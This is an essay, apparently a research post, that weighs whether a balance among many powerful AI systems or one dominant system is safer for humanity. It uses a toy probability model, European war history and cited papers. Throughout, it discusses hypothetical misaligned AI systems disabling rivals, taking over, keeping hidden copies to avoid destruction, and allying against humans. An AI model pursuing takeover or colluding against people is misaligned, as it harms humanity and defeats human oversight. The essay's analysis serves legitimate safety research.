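Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a model of lead, attack and defence times to predict when one AI system could disable its rivals, and they hope that none can. They suppose that only one powerful AI system in ten is aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If a single system defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is aligned. If a hundred systems survive, about ten will be aligned, and those ten can bargain and fight for humans. Humans might also have some influence over the other ninety by joining a coalition, which is how small states often get their way.

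Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make an exception for long wars that nobody wins, in which humanity could become a "civilian casualty" even if many of the systems were aligned. They concede that if lasting conflict is likely enough, humans might do better to gamble once on a single system. They favor many systems only tentatively, and say that anyone who disagrees should reverse the paper's recommendations.

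The thought experiment assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others', so there is only about a 2 per cent chance that fewer than five of a hundred systems are aligned. But developers copy one another's methods, and a flaw in a shared method could misalign all hundred. In the extreme case, a hundred systems are no better than one, with a 90 per cent chance that none is aligned. More varied systems would reduce this danger, but as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit, developers might then be unable to use the same technique to align them all.

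### How much risk of war is acceptable?

The following inequality is original and meant only as an illustration. It uses four probabilities:

- a is the chance that a single dominant system spares humans. It has to allow for people who die while that system is defeating its rivals.
- m is the chance that many systems spare humans if they never fight a great war.
- w is the chance that they do fight one.
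- d is the chance that such a war ruins humans, by killing all or nearly all of them.

Many systems are safer if m(1 − wd) > a, or equivalently if wd, the overall chance of ruin through war, is below 1 − a/m. The table gives this limit for m = 0.6.

| Chance that a single system spares humans (a) | Highest acceptable chance of ruin through war (wd) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 |
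| 0.6 or more | None |

If a is 0.1, many systems would still be slightly safer than one even if war were certain and ruined humans four times out of five. If a is 0.5, many systems stop being safer once there is an even chance of war and such a war would ruin humans one time in three. A reader who is unsure about war but confident that a single system would be hostile can therefore prefer many systems.

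The answer depends heavily on whether sparing humans means being aligned with them or only keeping them alive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that a single system is about as likely to be safe as it is to be aligned, which in their example is a chance of 0.1. But a misaligned system without rivals might still keep people alive. If Greenblatt's guess that humanity would survive 75 per cent of AI takeovers applies to a single misaligned system, and one system in ten is aligned, a rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.78. Many systems at peace would also be more likely to keep people alive. If m is then 0.9, the limit on wd is only 0.14.

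Humans who survived under a misaligned ruler would still be powerless. If that counts as failure, *a* stays near 0.1, and having many systems looks much better than having one. The case for a balance among AI systems is therefore stronger if the goal is for humans to keep some power than if it is only for them to survive.

### Wars that keep coming back

A balance of power can survive one great war and then produce another. If each war has a 5 per cent chance of ruining humans, the chance that at least one of ten wars does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With m at 0.6, having many systems stops being safer for humans than having a single dominant one at the fourth war if a is 0.5, and at the thirty-fifth if a is 0.1.

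At the European rate of one general war every forty years, four wars would take about 160 years and thirty-five would take 1,400. Both are short periods for systems that might last for millions of years. If the wars never end and each carries the same risk of ruining humans, however small, ruin is almost certain. The total risk stays low only if the wars stop or become less dangerous. If the first war had a 5 per cent chance of ruining humans and each later war had half the chance of the one before it, the total risk would stay below 10 per cent however many wars there were. A merger or a well-inspected treaty among the systems could end the wars.

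A war could also end the balance by leaving one winner, as happened when Rome and Qin defeated their rival states. Humans would then face the gamble on a single ruler that the balance was meant to avoid, after living through the war as well. Delaying that gamble would have been worthwhile only if people had used the time to get better at aligning AI systems, or if aligned systems were more likely to win.

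### What ten general wars suggest about w and d

If general wars broke out at random at the old European rate, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 92 per cent. The world has gone 81 years without one, which would happen 13 per cent of the time at that rate. This is some evidence that w has fallen for states with nuclear weapons, but little evidence about AI systems, which may have no equivalent deterrent.

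Calendar years may also be the wrong measure of how often general wars could occur. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a forecast that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. If new technology shifts relative power, and those shifts lead to wars, a decade could contain as many occasions for a general war as a century used to.

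Rendall and colleagues write mainly about the United States and China, but several of their reasons for expecting war would also apply to rival AI systems. They point out that AI capability is hard to measure, and that one side may enter a crisis without knowing that the other has already broken into its computers. Each side could then expect to win.

They also give three reasons to doubt that governments would start a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as science fiction. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and an attack might not destroy the rival's AI programme. The first reason gives little reassurance about a balance among AI systems, because an AI system would be less likely to underestimate another. The third could matter more, since a system with hidden copies would be hard to destroy.

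None of the ten general wars on Levy's list destroyed the population of the states that fought it. This record is weak statistical evidence about d. If each war had carried a 5 per cent risk of doing so, there would still have been about a 60 per cent chance that none of the ten did. Even with a 25 per cent risk, the chance would have been about one in eighteen.

A better reason to think d was low is that the armies had no means of killing everyone. Soldiers in the 1630s could empty a district, but they could not poison the air or block the sun over a continent. That reason weakened after 1945 and would be weaker still in a war between AI systems that could invent new weapons.

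The record is more useful on wars that kill many people but not everyone. The inequality can include these wars if a and m stand for the expected share of people who survive without a great war, and d for the share a great war kills. The German lands lost perhaps a third of their people in the Thirty Years' War. If a war that deadly were certain, wd would be 0.33. With m at 0.6, many systems would still be better if a were 0.1, but worse if a were 0.5.

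### Rulers who needed their people

European rulers needed taxes and soldiers, so they had a selfish reason to keep their own subjects alive. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) asks whether a misaligned superintelligence would have a similar reason to keep humans alive, even if it cared nothing for human welfare.

Suppose the AI can either take everything people produce this year, worth S, or take a moderate amount, T, every year. If it takes everything, it gets only a small amount, s, each year afterwards, because people have moved to a rival's territory or stopped producing more than they need. It does at least as well by taking T every year if δ(S − s) ≥ S − T, where δ is again the value of next year's income relative to this year's. If S is 10, T is 4 and s is 1, δ must be at least two-thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural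 lifespan.

The condition is the same with or without rivals. With rivals, people can flee to a system that takes less from them. Under a single ruler they have nowhere to go, but the ruler still loses income if it ruins them. Thompson's argument therefore raises both a and m, though it implies people would live better with a choice of rulers.

In this model, no system can take anything from its rivals. If systems could fight, they might become less patient. Suppose an AI would normally value next year's income at 0.95 of this year's, but a war gives it an even chance of surviving the year. Its δ falls to about 0.48, and taking everything now becomes the better choice. An army passing through a district had the same incentive. A secure ruler can wait for future taxes, and this is a strong economic argument for a single system.

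For flight to protect people, someone must also be willing to take them in. Strasbourg expelled its refugees in 1636. In wartime, a rival AI might likewise expel the people who had fled to it if they used more energy than their work was worth.

Eventually an AI might have no use for human labour. Thompson replies that even a system better than humans at everything could gain by leaving simple work to them, because its computing power would be more valuable elsewhere. This argument from comparative advantage holds only if people produce more than the land and energy that support them could produce in other uses. If solar panels on a wheat field could power machines that did more than the farmers who lived on the wheat, the AI would gain by taking the field, an option no prince had in the 1630s.

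### Recovery and shared needs

The German lands took two or three generations to regain their 1618 population. They could recover because the survivors still had land to farm and because later wars killed a much smaller share of the population. If AI systems fought ten wars in quick succession, and each war killed a third of the people still alive, fewer than 2 per cent would remain. Humans might also be unable to recover if machines had occupied the land or damaged the climate.

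European armies needed food and water just as the people around them did, so they could not stay long in a place they had ruined. The French in Portugal, for example, had to leave or starve. An AI system could keep fighting in a region with no clean water or living crops, as long as its machines still had power.

However, the comparison with European wars may be too pessimistic in one respect. Machines would not eat villagers' grain or spread plague and typhus, so a war between them might cause little hunger or disease if farms, the water supply and hospitals kept working. So d could be far lower or far higher than in the 1630s, depending on whether the systems attacked things that people also needed.

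### The case for many systems

Mistakes are easier to correct when no system controls everything. If one of many systems is misaligned, the others may be able to restrain it, and developers can learn from the failure before they build the next one. A single dominant system that was misaligned would probably stop developers from building another.

Aligned systems might also have influence out of proportion to their numbers. Suppose two camps of misaligned systems have 45 members each, and the other ten systems are aligned. Whichever camp the ten join will be stronger, so they could ask both camps to protect humans in return for their support. The AI Futures Project's fictional scenario, in which the loyal Elara-3 secures the Earth for humanity, fits Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's idea that a few advocates can be enough.

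Deterrence could keep a balance among AI systems peaceful. Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon doubts AI could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces, because even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome countermeasures. If he is right, AI systems allied with nuclear states would have good reason to avoid a general war. That reason would be weaker for systems with no cities or people of their own to lose.

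Hendrycks and colleagues call their plan for deterring rival AI projects a "Multipolar Strategy", but the powers they mean are human governments, not superintelligences.

### The case against relying on a balance

Aligned systems may not stay aligned. Rendall and colleagues warn that this is a particular danger if the systems have to compete with powerful misaligned ones. An aligned system uses some of its resources to help people, while its rivals can use everything to grow. Suppose two systems start with equal resources, and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other, which helps people, grows by 9 per cent. After a century, the system that helps people has 29 per cent of their combined resources. It would then have to help people less or accept that it could no longer protect them. In either case m falls, even without a war.

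Rendall and colleagues fear that governments racing to build these systems would neglect safety, which could make any of the systems less likely to be aligned. This would lower both a and m, so it is more an argument against racing than for a single winner.

Peace among AI systems could be bad for humans as well. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AI systems with conflicting goals would still join forces against people, which challenges the idea that humans can stay safe by playing the systems off against one another. Russia, Prussia and Austria did something similar when they partitioned Poland. Once each could take a share of its land, they had no use for Poland as a partner.

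The partitions also show why m and w can't be judged separately. AI systems that bargain well with one another are less likely to fight but better able to divide up what humans own. Suppose a great war would ruin humans half the time. If better bargaining cuts w from 0.5 to 0.1 but also cuts m from 0.6 to 0.4, humans' chance of being spared falls from 0.45 to 0.38. Treaties among AI systems therefore help humans only if someone represents humans in the negotiations.

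*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, favours having many AI systems but accepts that the worst case could be much the same as with a single system. In that case, the AI systems would use humans as slaves until they no longer needed them, then let them die of famine or disease. The dissertation hopes that rival systems would block one another's plans, but this is less likely if they have reached a settlement.

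If the only aim is human survival, the case for having many AI systems is weak unless a single dominant system would very probably kill everyone. If misaligned dominant systems would usually keep people alive, even a 15 or 20 per cent chance of ruin through war could make having many systems the worse choice, and we cannot rule out a risk that large from the history of general wars. If the aim is for humans to keep some control over their future, having many systems still looks better, provided that some of them are aligned and stay aligned.

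Trying to create a balance has its own risks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that more AI projects would shorten the leader's advantage and make a balance more likely. But more projects would also make it harder for humans to agree never to build power-seeking systems, or to detect and disable those that appeared. They therefore doubt that increasing the number of projects would make humans safer overall, even though they prefer many systems to one. They have more confidence in better computer defences, which could protect both people and AI systems from other AI systems.
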